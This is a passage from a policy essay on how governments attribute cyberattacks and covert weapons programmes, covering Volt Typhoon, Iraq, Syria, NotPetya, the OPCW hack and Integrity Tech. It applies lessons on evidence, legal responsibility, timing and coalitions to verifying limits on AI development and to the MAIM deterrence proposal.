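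Some officials left more room for doubt than others. A statement published by the US Transportation Security Administration (TSA, 2024) said the evidence "strongly suggest[s]" that China was preparing destructive attacks. FBI Director Christopher Wray, quoted in The Record, said outright that the hackers were preparing "to cause real-world harm to American citizens". OODA Loop (2024), a security news site, noted that everything exposed so far counted as espionage. Canada's cyber agency, which joined the warning, thought the direct threat to Canadian infrastructure was probably lower than that to American infrastructure.

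This judgement was easier than a similar one about AI would be, partly because the agencies had decades of experience of how ordinary spies behave and could recognise a departure from it. Nobody has a comparable record of how a forbidden AI project differs from a commercial one. The intrusions were also wrong whatever their purpose, so removing the hackers would have been right even if the agencies had misread their intentions.

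### Iraq's weapons and Syria's reactor

Searching for secret weapons programmes has given governments more experience of judging unfinished projects. Scher suggests that agencies could look for covert AI research in similar ways, through informants and intercepted communications, but expects it to be harder to find because only the chips and data centres leave much physical trace.

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies judged with high confidence that Iraq was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The US and its allies invaded in March 2003. The inspectors they sent afterwards found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and established that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991.

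Analysts wrongly inferred from Iraq's history of concealment that it still had such weapons. Iraq had developed them before 1991 and lied to inspectors about them, so analysts took a lack of evidence in 2002 as a sign that it was hiding them well. Because they now expected to find nothing whether or not the weapons existed, finding nothing could not change their minds.

They also read a purpose into equipment that had several uses. Iraq had tried to buy thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. Specialists at the US Department of Energy thought, correctly, that the tubes were more likely to be for conventional rockets. Much of the evidence that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one defector, code-named Curveball, who had made it up.

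US officials had wrongly suspected Iraq before. In 1998 hackers took control of more than 500 government and private computer systems, and the Clinton administration suspected Iraq because of the timing of US strikes there. The culprits were two teenagers from California and one from Israel, as American University recounts. Finding them cleared Iraq. Investigators couldn't clear Iraq that way in 2002, because the weapons programmes analysts were looking for didn't exist and so there was no other culprit to find. An AI developer wrongly accused of running a dangerous project could be in the same position if no such project exists.

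In the Syrian case, analysts were right about the main point and admitted what they didn't know. On 6 September 2007 Israel bombed a building at Al Kibar, in the Syrian desert. The following April, US officials released photographs taken inside it during construction and said it had been a nuclear reactor, built with North Korean help. They had high confidence that it was a reactor but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme, partly because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the used fuel. Syria denied the allegations. In 2011 the International Atomic Energy Agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

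The building's design was good evidence of its function. The photographs showed parts that closely matched North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and few other buildings would contain them. The reactor's purpose was harder to prove. It had no visible power lines and seemed poorly suited to research, so producing plutonium was the obvious remaining explanation, but the analysts didn't let this process of elimination raise their confidence beyond what the physical evidence supported. President George W. Bush decided against a US strike partly because of their low confidence rating. Israel, which was much closer to the reactor, attacked anyway.

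Most of what outsiders can see of an AI project is ambiguous, as the aluminium tubes were. Thousands of chips can serve a forbidden training run or an ordinary business. Evidence comparable to the photographs from inside the reactor would be something like the training code, the test results or the instructions to staff.

### Sabotaging a project before completion

Some strategists want governments to act on this kind of judgement before a rival's project is finished. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They think the first country to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) might dominate all the others, so rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. The sabotage could range from covert interference to cyberattacks and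 missile strikes. Knowing this, each country would hesitate to try to build it.

Nuclear deterrence requires a country to know who attacked it so that it can retaliate, but MAIM relies on prevention, so a country has to identify the project while there is still time to stop it. It must also judge whether the project is a bid for dominance or something more like a consumer chatbot, how close it is to succeeding, and how far ahead it is. Attributing the project after completion would be useless if its owner were already too powerful to stop.

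Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that MAIM "doesn't depend on attribution". They mean attribution of the sabotage, which a developer may fear even if nobody could prove who was behind it. Saboteurs still have to know which project to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja also want countries to communicate their growing alarm by starting with mild sabotage and escalating. That only works if the developer recognises the damage as sabotage and has a good idea who caused it.

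Critics doubt that rivals could see enough. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves gradually and no single step clearly calls for an attack. Arnold thinks chips and data centres are unreliable measures of progress because better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek surprised US policymakers in January 2025 with R1, which cost much less to develop than comparable American models.

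MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) adds that even developers can't predict how good their next model will be at a task such as finding software flaws, and that a model can gain further abilities after training. Foreign spies would therefore be guessing at something the project's own staff don't know. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that because AI can't be counted like planes or missiles, two countries may disagree about who is ahead and could go to war with each expecting to win.

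Hendrycks proposes watching for what he calls an intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human involvement. He and Khoja think the process would take months or years to produce superintelligence, leaving rivals time to notice it and respond. Other forecasters think it might take days or weeks. Nobody has seen a recursion, so these are only forecasts. Even if the slower one is right, rivals would still have to recognise when the recursion had started. MIRI expects AI to speed up research smoothly, so the last human contribution might disappear without any change that a satellite or power meter could detect.

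Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but it only shows that MAIM isn't to blame for the problem. They also argue that a threat can work without an exact threshold. The US has never said precisely which cyberattacks it would answer with nuclear weapons, and nobody has used a cyberattack to take down its power grid. But while vague threats may have discouraged an attack on US infrastructure, they didn't stop Volt Typhoon from spending years getting into position for one, and MAIM is supposed to deter preparation.

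Transparency would help, and *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that the threat of sabotage would give countries the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI considers this circular, because a country needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that spying is enough to begin with and that inspections can come later. They think a rival would amply confirm its hostile intentions if it refused to be open and protected its project more heavily despite repeated warnings.

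Inferring guilt from a refusal to admit inspectors is close to the reasoning that failed in Iraq. A developer has good reasons to protect its data centre and keep inspectors out even if it is doing nothing forbidden, since thieves and foreign spies want its weights. Refusal should count as evidence of guilt only to the extent that guilty developers refuse more often than innocent ones. If 90% of guilty developers and 60% of innocent ones refused, a refusal would raise the probability of guilt from 27% to only about 36%.

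MIRI would rather draw the line much earlier, such as at making advanced chips or gathering many of them in one place. Those activities are easier to see, and an accuser wouldn't have to prove what the chips were for. But the rule would also stop many harmless projects and delay their possible benefits. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. A government can strengthen its defences when it is only 27% sure of its suspicion, but it would need to be far surer before ordering a missile strike.

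### Whether to expose a project early

Publishing a suspicion early can help the people at risk. Rob Joyce, then the NSA's director of cybersecurity, said knowledge of China's pre-positioning had helped the agency and its partners find intrusions into critical infrastructure and strengthen likely targets. A water company could check its network for Volt Typhoon's methods without waiting for China to admit responsibility.

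An accusation may help the accused work out how the accuser knew. Emily Goldman, a strategist at US Cyber Command, told American University that the US may decide not to attribute an attack, even when it could, to protect its methods. Losing a source does more harm while a project is still under way, because the government needs that source to find out what happens next. If only ten engineers have seen a training plan, publishing a detail from it could expose the informant within days. The developer might also assume that anyone who could read the plan had stolen the methods in it. In his essay for AI Frontiers, Arnold warns that there is only a fine line between spying to monitor a rival's progress and spying to catch up.

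Exposing an AI project early would also achieve less than exposing Volt Typhoon did. Outsiders can't protect themselves from a training run by updating their software, so exposure helps mainly by pressuring the developer or its government. A government might do better to publish early when its evidence comes from commercial satellite pictures, which it can show without losing anything, and to wait or complain privately when the evidence depends on a single informant. But a private complaint also warns the developer. Bush favoured exposing the Syrian reactor and demanding that Syria dismantle it. Israel feared that this would give Syria time to protect the site, and bombed it without warning.

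## Legal responsibility and standards of proof

To retaliate lawfully against another state, a government has to show that the state broke an international obligation and that the act that broke it counts as the state's own. Good reasons for suspicion are not enough. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025) calls the second step legal attribution, and distinguishes it from technical attribution, which identifies machines and methods, and political attribution, which is a public statement of blame. A government is free to blame another state publicly, but doing so doesn't by itself entitle it to take countermeasures, which are otherwise illegal acts that a state may use against another state that has wronged it.

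### When an act counts as a state's

The rules come from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. The articles aren't a treaty, but courts and scholars widely treat the ones on attribution as customary law, which binds states because they follow it and accept it as law.

Article 4 covers the state's own organs, such as its army and intelligence agencies. Under Article 7, a state is responsible for their actions even when they disobey orders. A military officer who uses official equipment to shut down another country's power grid without permission still acts for the state, but one who uses his access purely to enrich himself does not. If Mandiant was right that Unit 61398 was behind APT1, China was responsible for the hacking whether or not its leaders knew about it. The link between the group and the unit therefore mattered most in law,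 though it was the weakest step in Mandiant's argument.

A private company can also count as a state organ if it depends completely on the state and has no freedom in how it operates. Chen and colleagues give the hypothetical example of an emergency team that includes a private security company but remains under the government's full authority.

Article 5 covers bodies outside the state that domestic law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a company that a statute authorises to intercept calls for the police. The state is responsible for what the company does in that role, even if the company exceeds its authority.

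Article 8 covers private parties who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The usual test is "effective control", which the International Court of Justice set out in 1986 in Nicaragua v. United States. The US had financed, trained and armed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government. The court held that this support did not make the contras' abuses acts of the US, because Nicaragua had not shown that the US controlled the operations in which the abuses took place. The court did hold the US responsible for the separate wrong of arming and training the contras.

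Weaker links to a state therefore have different legal effects:

| What an accuser can prove | Whether the private party's act becomes the state's |
|---|---|
| The state ordered the operation | Yes |
| The state controlled that particular operation | Yes |
| The state funded or equipped the group | Not by itself, though the support may be a wrong of its own |
| The state knew about the operation | No |
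| The state could have stopped the operation but didn't | No, but the state may answer for its own inaction if it had a duty to act |

### A hacking contractor

On 8 October 2026, ten agencies from seven countries published a joint warning, the FBI's *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026). It concerns hackers "enabled by" Integrity Technology Group, a security company in Beijing. The same day, the US announced it had seized seven internet domains connected with two of the company's tools. One, Microscan, searched networks for weaknesses. The other, FishHub, helped hackers trick people into opening malicious files. FishHub's confirmed victims included about 20 Taiwanese universities, according to The Tribune's *US disrupts Chinese-linked hacking network, seizes 7 domains*.

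The accusers describe several roles for Integrity Tech. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) alleges that hackers working for the company operated and used the tools, and says the company has contracts with the Chinese government. According to The Vanguard USA's *FBI seizes Integrity Tech tools amid Flax Typhoon advisory*, the court documents describe Microscan as looking for weaknesses that the company's clients would later exploit. The agencies' warning, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Allies Warn of Cyber Threat from China’s Integrity Technology Group*, describes staff who build tools "for use and sale", host infrastructure and break into networks.

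The law treats these roles differently. If a Chinese intelligence officer broke into a university with a tool bought from Integrity Tech, the intrusion was China's act under Article 4, whatever the company knew. If the company's own staff broke in, an accuser has to use one of the other tests to attribute the intrusion to China.

Complete dependence looks unlikely, since a company that sells tools for profit presumably makes some of its own decisions. Under Article 5, the accuser would have to point to a Chinese law that gives the company governmental authority, and an ordinary contract isn't enough. The remaining basis is that the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. In 2024 Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, said the company gathered intelligence and carried out reconnaissance for Chinese security agencies, according to Cybernews' *US targets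 alleged China-linked hacking network with domain seizures*. *US Seizes 7 Domains Used by China-Linked Hackers to Target Critical Infrastructure* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the US Treasury went further when it imposed sanctions in January 2025, alleging that the company's hackers worked at the Chinese government's direction.

If the Treasury can prove that the state directed specific operations, it has what Article 8 requires. Proving that the state directed the company's business in general might not be enough, for the same reason that general support for the contras wasn't. The best evidence would be an order from a ministry naming a university, followed by a break-in there and delivery of the stolen emails. The agencies found that in some cases only internet addresses in the Chinese city of Xiamen could reach the stolen data. That suggests where the recipients were, but not whether they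 worked for the government.

The company said the January 2025 allegations had no factual basis, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the October ones as politically motivated. A US judge approved the seizures, but a seizure warrant requires only "probable cause", which is far less than prosecutors need for a conviction. The Justice Department announced no criminal charges with the seizures, so it has not had to prove the company's links to the state at trial.

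Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has accused three other Chinese companies of providing cyber services to China's intelligence services. NCSC's *UK allies expose China tech companies enabling cyber campaign* describes them as part of a commercial market that also includes data brokers and hackers for hire. A company in such a market might break into one network on a ministry's orders and another in the hope of selling what it found. Only the first break-in would be the state's act under Article 8, although both might leave identical traces.

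### A private AI laboratory

With AI, an accuser must first identify which international obligation the development of a dangerous model breaks. The limits on training that Koopmanschap and Barten compare are only proposals, so a state that exceeds one is not yet breaking a commitment. Existing treaties may cover what a state does with a model. A government that used one to develop nerve gas for its army would violate the ban on chemical weapons, just as it would if its chemists worked without AI. It is much harder to say what obligation a state breaks by training a general-purpose model that might one day help a terrorist make nerve gas.

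Suppose governments agree on a limit and a private laboratory exceeds it. The laboratory's government is a customer if it only buys access to the finished model. Subsidies and cheap electricity are support, like the money for the contras. A ministry that ordered the oversized training run would be responsible under Article 8, and one that approved each stage of it might have effective control. Some of the 2026 accusations about distillation use the phrase "likely with Chinese government awareness". Awareness is only knowledge, so it would not meet Article 8 even if the accusers proved it.

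AI agents make the question of instructions harder. Chen and colleagues warn that automated systems can obscure the human involvement that state responsibility traditionally depends on. If the agents that broke into Hugging Face had belonged to a military laboratory, its government could hardly have escaped responsibility by saying that they exceeded their instructions. That excuse already fails for soldiers under Article 7, though lawyers could still argue about whether software that nobody told to attack is comparable to a disobedient officer. If the laboratory were private, a claim under Article 8 would usually fail if the government had given no order, even if it were the laboratory's biggest customer.

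A treaty could avoid much of this difficulty, because Article 55 lets states agree on special rules. They could make each government responsible for every large training run on its territory, whoever ordered it. An accuser would then need to prove only where the run took place and how large it was. Both can be hard to establish, but they are easier to check than what a minister and a chief executive said to each other in private.

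Treaty negotiators would also have to decide who is responsible when a company exceeds the limit on rented chips. If Tencent did so in a Japanese data centre, Japan, China or both could be held liable. Governments might also refuse liability for hidden sites they knew nothing about, and offer only to take reasonable steps to prevent violations. An accuser would then again have to argue about what the government knew and what it should have done.

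### How sure to be, and how much to publish

The standard of proof is how sure an accuser must be before acting. One way to set it is to compare the costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that the accused state is responsible, W the harm done by punishing an innocent state, and M the harm done by letting a guilty one escape. Punishment does less expected harm than restraint if

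$$p>\frac{W}{W+M}$$

If punishing an innocent state is as bad as failing to punish a guilty one, the accuser needs to be more than 50% confident. If it is nine times worse, the accuser needs to be more than 90% confident. Governments would disagree about how bad each mistake is, and international law doesn't supply the figures. Its rules on evidence are notoriously underdeveloped even outside cybersecurity, according to *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution* (Eichensehr, 2020).

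As of May 2020, the US, Britain, France and the Netherlands maintained that public attribution was a political decision rather than a legal one. Eichensehr criticises them for trying to block the development of a legal standard for evidence. She accepts that a government may keep quiet about an attack even if it knows who did it. But if it accuses another state, she wants international law to require it to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the accusation.

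One of her reasons is that companies and researchers could then test the accusation. Another is that governments can't develop rules for cyberspace without knowing what states do there.

Attribution can also affect people who never see the evidence. The NotPetya cyberattack cost some companies hundreds of millions of dollars. After the US and its allies attributed it to Russia's military, insurers refused to pay, citing policy exclusions for cyberwar. In a lawsuit over the 2015 theft of US government personnel records, an appeals court ruled that the risk of identity theft was enough for the victims to sue. A dissenting judge thought the thieves were more likely foreign spies with no interest in fraud.

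Eichensehr's proposal would work better for the part of an accusation that describes the hacking than for the part that blames a state. The October 2026 warning comes with a downloadable list of technical traces, so a company can check whether the same hackers have been in its network. But those traces don't show whether a ministry gave Integrity Tech its orders. Proof of that would probably be an intercepted message or an informant's account, which governments have the strongest reasons to keep secret. So a government could meet a loose version of her standard by publishing plenty of evidence about the hacking but almost none about the state's role.

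After the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, outsiders could not examine the records of the monitoring tools that reportedly helped the US trace the attack to North Korea, so they could not use them to judge whether the accusation was well founded. Sceptics could doubt the accusation without believing that the government was lying, because intelligence agencies can be honestly wrong, as they were about Iraq.

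The WannaCry investigation later gave outsiders more evidence to examine, because the FBI tied malware from the Sony attack to other Lazarus tools, and Lazarus to North Korea. This evidence strengthened the original finding, but it came from the same government, and no one could tell from the code who had ordered the attack on Sony. If investigators had assumed from the start that Lazarus attacked Sony, some of the later evidence would also be less independent than it looks.

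### Independent investigators

Companies and think tanks have proposed an international body to attribute state-sponsored cyberattacks. It could examine evidence from several victims and, if governments trusted it, check secret material without publishing it. In the Polish case, such a body might have seen both ESET's malware data and CERT Polska's network records before choosing between Sandworm and Static Tundra.

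Eichensehr would add such a body to the existing governments, companies and researchers rather than replace them. That seems wise, because a single official investigator could make a mistake that nobody else could correct. Her standard also depends on outsiders who can repeat the work.

In October 2026 governments were still making their own accusations against Integrity Tech. They would understandably be reluctant to hand this task to an international body, which would need their intelligence and might then publicly disagree with them. The accused state would also have little reason to cooperate, and could dismiss the result as biased.

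Some of these obstacles would be smaller for AI, because governments could agree on inspections before anyone was under suspicion:

| Obstacle | After a cyberattack | Under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Victims and intelligence agencies decide what to share | Smaller at declared sites, where inspectors could have a right to chip records, power readings and logs |
| Standard of proof | Governments argue about it when they already know who is accused | Smaller, because they could fix permitted error rates in advance |
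| Protection of secrets | Publication may expose intelligence sources | Probably larger, because inspectors could also learn training methods or expose weights to theft |
| Deciding what counts as a violation | A break-in is usually wrong whatever its purpose | Small for a FLOP limit, much larger for a rule about purpose or danger |
| Undeclared activity | Most of the attacker's preparation is hidden | Still large, because inspectors can't examine sites they don't know about |

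Access rights would need to let inspectors choose what to examine, which METR's investigators could not do at OpenAI. If inspectors can read only the logs a developer selects, they can confirm a confession more easily than an innocent explanation, because the missing logs might contradict the explanation.

Governments would also have to use the powers they agreed on. Members of the chemical weapons treaty have never used their power to request short-notice inspections. Routine inspections might work better for AI because nobody has to make an accusation to start them, and regular visits don't reveal whether a government's rivals suspect it.

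## How long attribution takes, and how governments name a culprit together

A government with good evidence may still name the culprit too late to change anything. The victim has to notice the act, investigators have to reach a private finding, ministers have to decide whether to publish it, and officials have to prepare any sanctions or criminal charges.

How soon a victim notices an attack depends mostly on what the attackers want. Victims notice at once when an attack disables their computers, but Volt Typhoon kept its access to some American networks for at least five years. The later steps are easier to compare, and *Attribution* (Bendiek and Schulze, 2021) gives dates for many of them. The table below counts days from the start of each attack. It includes Cloud Hopper, in which hackers linked to China's Ministry of State Security broke into companies that manage other firms' computers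 and used that access to reach those firms. It also includes an attempt by Russian officers to hack the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague.

| Attack | Private finding, if known | Coordinated or official accusation | US charges | EU sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 12 May 2017 | June 2017 | 220 | About 490 | 1,175 |
| NotPetya, 27 June 2017 | By January 2018 | 233 | 1,210 | 1,129 |
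| Olympic Destroyer, 9 February 2018 | Not known | 983 | 983 | None in the first package |
| Cloud Hopper, 2016 | Not known | At least 700 | At least 700 | At least 1,300 |
| OPCW, 13 April 2018 | Same day | 174 | 174 | 839 |
| Polish energy grid, 29 December 2025 | Not known | 196 | None known | 196, in a wider package |
| Hugging Face, 11 July 2026 | 9 days | 10, by OpenAI itself | None known | None known |

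The median delay for the six government accusations is about seven and a half months. These attacks are famous, so they may not be typical. OODA Loop's commentary *Hacking Blame Games Don’t Work* notes that US presidents also took several months to blame Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee in 2016 and China for the 2021 hack of Microsoft's Exchange email servers.

The *Attribution Tracker* from the European Repository of Cyber Incidents (EuRepoC), a research database, suggests shorter delays. It covers cases since 2022, and most attributions in it come within four months of an incident's start, although some take 50 months or more. But the tracker also counts security companies' reports, officials' leaks and hackers' boasts. Official accusations and criminal charges take longer than leaks and boasts.

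EuRepoC also finds that the average delay is falling. If EuRepoC groups cases by the year of the attack, that may be partly an illusion, because the slow attributions of recent attacks haven't been made yet. For example, if half of all attributions always took two months and the other half 26, the average would be 14 months for attacks in 2022 but only two for attacks in the past year.

### What happens during the delay

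In the OPCW case, the detective work is unusually easy to separate from the politics. *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* (Egloff and Smeets, 2021) reconstructs the case from press reports and government statements. On 10 April 2018 four officers of Russia's GRU landed in Amsterdam on diplomatic passports. The next day they began to scout the OPCW's headquarters, and British intelligence warned the Dutch. On 13 April Dutch counter-intelligence officers stopped them in a car parked nearby and confiscated their phones, a wi-fi antenna and hacking equipment. The Dutch also found receipts for a taxi ride from the GRU's barracks to the airport in Moscow.

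There was little left to investigate about who these men worked for, yet the Dutch government waited until 4 October to tell the public. It spent nearly all of the 174 days on political work, deciding whether and how to go public and persuading other governments to issue statements too. It could wait that long because nothing leaked.

Other cases are less clear. In June 2017, about a month after WannaCry, the NSA and its British counterpart GCHQ linked the attack to a North Korean intelligence agency with "moderate certainty". When Britain publicly accused North Korea, the Foreign Office cited an assessment that North Korean actors were "highly likely" to be responsible. The first phrase describes confidence and the second likelihood, so outsiders can't tell how much the evidence had improved. In Poland, CERT Polska published its findings by the end of January 2026, and governments made their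 accusation more than five months later. They may have spent some of that time checking whether the culprit was Sandworm or Static Tundra.

The EU imposed its first cyber sanctions on 30 July 2020, 896 days after the US and its allies had blamed Russia for NotPetya. It took 456 days after that accusation to complete the legal rules for such sanctions, and another 440 to use them. Bendiek and Schulze blame the slowness partly on the need for all member states to agree. Only a few members can attribute attacks themselves and are also willing to share what they know, since sharing intelligence may expose its source. People on the sanctions list can also challenge it in the EU's highest court, so officials need evidence that will stand up there, which they wouldn't need just to make an accusation.

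### NotPetya, from attack to indictment

On 27 June 2017, the day before Ukraine's Constitution Day, attackers released the NotPetya malware through the update system of M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian tax program. NotPetya collected passwords from each computer and used them to copy itself to others. It could also spread with EternalBlue, a tool stolen from the NSA that exploited a flaw in Windows. A multinational company could lose computers around the world because its office in Ukraine used M.E.Doc.

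In Ukraine the malware hit the central bank, Kyiv's main airport, the city's metro and the agency that manages the area around the Chernobyl nuclear plant. Elsewhere it disrupted 80 hospitals and other medical facilities in one American health system. The shipping company Maersk and the delivery company TNT Express each estimated its losses at more than $300 million.

Estimates of NotPetya's total cost differ widely. ICDS's *Responding to “the Most Destructive and Costly Cyberattack in History”* (2018), from an Estonian think tank, gives a worldwide figure of over $1 billion, whereas Bendiek and Schulze give about $10 billion. The US Department of Justice later counted nearly $1 billion in losses for three victims alone, which makes the higher estimate more plausible. The counts of infected machines also conflict. ICDS says NotPetya disabled 10% of Ukraine's computers, but Bendiek and Schulze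 count only about 49,000 affected systems in 65 countries, and both could be right only if Ukraine had fewer than half a million computers.

The fake ransom demand at first led analysts to mistake the malware for a new version of Petya, which criminals had used for extortion since 2016. But victims who wanted their files back had to write to a single email address. Professional extortionists would hardly have relied on one address, because the provider could block it, as the provider in Berlin immediately did.

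Security companies soon connected NotPetya with the group behind earlier "KillDisk" attacks on Ukraine, according to EuRepoC's *MACI NotPetya* (2023). Some of the published reasons for blaming Russia were weak. FireEye cited Russian-language documents on one of the group's servers and the group's use of a software flaw presented at a Russian hacker conference. German police opened an investigation in 2017 but had not found enough evidence to charge anyone by the time Bendiek and Schulze wrote. In January 2018, the Washington Post reported that the CIA attributed the attack to the GRU with high confidence.

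Britain publicly accused Russia on 15 February 2018. The Foreign Office said that the National Cyber Security Centre had assessed that the Russian military was "almost certainly" responsible. Ministers then judged the Kremlin responsible, given "the high confidence assessment and the broader context". This wording separates the intelligence assessment from the political judgement.

The US followed within hours, according to Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018). The White House blamed the Russian military without giving a confidence level and promised "international consequences". Government Executive's *White House Threatens ‘Consequences’ for 2017 Russian Cyberattack* (2018) reports that an official, asked what these would be, replied, "We are not going to forecast our moves".

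Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other three members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, joined them. The Australian government condemned Russia's behaviour and the "grave risks" it posed (Australian Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade, *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*). New Zealand took part although the attack had not directly targeted it (SecurityWeek). Denmark, Estonia and Lithuania also blamed Russia, while Norway, Latvia, Sweden and Finland expressed concern and support. Ukraine attributed the attack to Russian hackers.

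Russia's embassy in London objected that the accusation was "not backed by any evidence", according to TASS's *Russian embassy calls UK Foreign Office’s accusations an attempt to demonize Russia* (2018). The British announcement contained no technical evidence. The number of governments involved doesn't make up for the missing evidence, because several may have relied on the same American or British intelligence.

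The accusers became more specific over time. In June 2018 the US imposed sanctions on Russian organisations that it believed had helped the hackers, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NotPetya*. That October Britain identified Sandworm as part of the GRU, and in February 2020 it named Unit 74455. In October 2020 the US indicted six of the unit's officers, in a case that also covered the Olympic attack. Governments had blamed Russia's military within eight months of NotPetya, but accusing individuals took more than three years.

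### How a coalition forms

The government with the best evidence decides how much of it to show its partners. Each partner then compares that evidence with its own and decides, under its own procedures, what it is prepared to say. Diplomats agree on a date and often on some common wording. Britain coordinated its NotPetya accusation with the US and other countries, according to Reuters sources cited by The Washington Times (2018).

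Governments can join an accusation without all saying the same thing. After the Dutch and British announcement about the OPCW, 17 states besides the US, along with the EU and NATO, made the accusation themselves, supported it or backed the Dutch, British and US governments in some other way. This flexibility lets large coalitions form quickly once the main accusers are ready. It also makes them look more united than they are, since a government may support an ally without examining the evidence.

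The EU's procedure is more formal. A member state proposes a response, and a working group on cyber issues examines the evidence with the help of lawyers and the EU's intelligence analysts. Ambassadors then decide whether the case needs more investigation, and sanctions require the agreement of all 27 governments. Suppose that each government has a 90% chance of being ready within a month, independently of the others. The chances that all five governments in a small alliance, or all 27 in the EU, will be ready are

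$$0.9^5\approx 59\%\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.9^{27}\approx 6\%$$

If any 20 of the 27 were enough, the chance would be over 99%. Real governments influence one another, so these figures only illustrate how much unanimity can slow a group down. The Five Eyes have also streamlined their procedure for joint accusations, according to Egloff and Smeets.

EuRepoC calls joint attributions "exceptionally rare", and its *Cyber Activity Balance 2025* found none that year for any incident targeting the EU. On 13 July 2026, however, Britain and the EU announced their first joint package of cyber sanctions and blamed Centre 16 of Russia's FSB for the Polish attack. NATO's governing council condemned Russia's cyber activities the same day, but said only that it "take[s] note" of the British and EU statements (Bir, 2026), which is weaker than repeating their accusations. Ukraine joined NATO's statement and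 welcomed the three announcements as a synchronised "triple blow", according to Interfax-Ukraine.

The governments made this accusation slightly faster than the one over NotPetya. Sanctions came with it, rather than years later, but Britain's sanctions seem to have been for other activities. The Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office says Britain's 24 targets include GRU leaders, people behind the password-stealing program Lumma Stealer, and managers of a media company that spreads false stories about Ukraine. It doesn't connect any of the 24 with Centre 16 or the attack on Poland.

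### Deciding whether to go public

Egloff and Smeets want governments to begin with what they hope to achieve. A public accusation might establish what behaviour is unacceptable, deter the attacker, force it to replace its tools, help victims defend themselves, strengthen an alliance or improve the standing of the agency that solved the case. Four sets of considerations then make going public easier or harder:

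| Consideration | What favours going public | The OPCW case |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Strong evidence and little risk to sources | The Dutch had caught the officers with their equipment |
| Severity | Serious harm, or conduct that the accuser itself avoids | The hack failed, and many states spy on international bodies |
| Geopolitics | A moment when the accusation serves other aims | Britain wanted support over a poisoning in Salisbury |
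| Follow-up | Penalties and allies ready | The US charged seven officers the same day, and other states gave their support |

The Salisbury case was the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter. OPCW scientists were testing samples of the poison, which explains the GRU's interest. Egloff and Smeets considered the attempted hack a poor case for setting a norm against espionage but a good one for resisting Russia more broadly.

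Timing can also give an accusation diplomatic value. In 2014 the US announced charges against members of China's Unit 61398 while the two countries were preparing a presidential summit. According to Egloff and Smeets, this made cybersecurity a priority for the two presidents. A government may also prefer to complain privately first and go public only if the other side continues.

Egloff and Smeets deliberately include no scoring system in their framework, because governments differ in what they know and can do. Two ministers could therefore apply it to the same attack and reach opposite decisions. The framework is more useful for finding what a government has overlooked than for deciding when to name a culprit publicly.

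### Whether accusations change behaviour

There is little systematic evidence on how public disclosures affect hacking groups. Egloff and Smeets cite a 2020 study by Armelli and colleagues at Columbia University, *Named but Hardly Shamed*, which examined the effects on nine groups. The researchers concluded that the disclosures had "unequivocally failed" if their purpose was to deter similar behaviour. But the groups' operations paused afterwards, so the disclosures may have slowed them down. Nine groups is a small sample, and a group that switched to tools nobody had yet detected could also appear to have paused.

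The most hopeful case is the September 2015 agreement between Presidents Obama and Xi, in which both countries promised not to steal secrets to help their own companies. OODA Loop reports that one security company saw less Chinese hacking between then and June 2016, while another still saw Chinese espionage after the agreement. Any improvement was short-lived, and because it followed criminal charges and direct negotiations as well as public accusations, nobody can tell how much the accusations contributed.

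The GRU's record isn't encouraging either. It sent officers to The Hague less than two months after the coordinated accusation over NotPetya, though it might have attempted more without the accusation, and it had an urgent reason to learn about the Salisbury tests. The later penalties may also have been too weak to deter anyone. Bendiek and Schulze found that Russian officers whom the EU sanctioned in 2020 were already under the same travel bans and asset freezes for other reasons. EuRepoC's *The Cyber Threat Landscape* counts only about one response for every eight incidents. In 2025, Bendiek and Bund's *Das Janus-Prinzip* still described the effect of the EU's diplomatic responses as highly disputed.

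Naming an attacker may change its victims' behavior more than its own. Anne Neuberger, then head of the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate, said network administrators fixed a flaw faster when they knew a foreign intelligence service was exploiting it. This is her impression rather than a measurement, but it gives governments a reason to name an attacker publicly even if the attacker ignores them.

### Accusing an AI developer in time

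All the government accusations in the table took longer than a 90-day training run would. If an informant reported a forbidden run of that length on day 20 and investigators needed 40 days to confirm it, governments would have 30 days to agree on an accusation before the run ended. The Dutch took 174 days to accuse the culprits after catching them in the act.

A developer's best way to make its site smaller is to train for longer on fewer chips, but this also gives a slow coalition more time to act. If the run lasts a year, and discovery and confirmation again take 60 days, the accusers have 305 days left. Four of the six government accusations in the table took less than a year in total, so accusers working at that speed could name the developer before the run ended.

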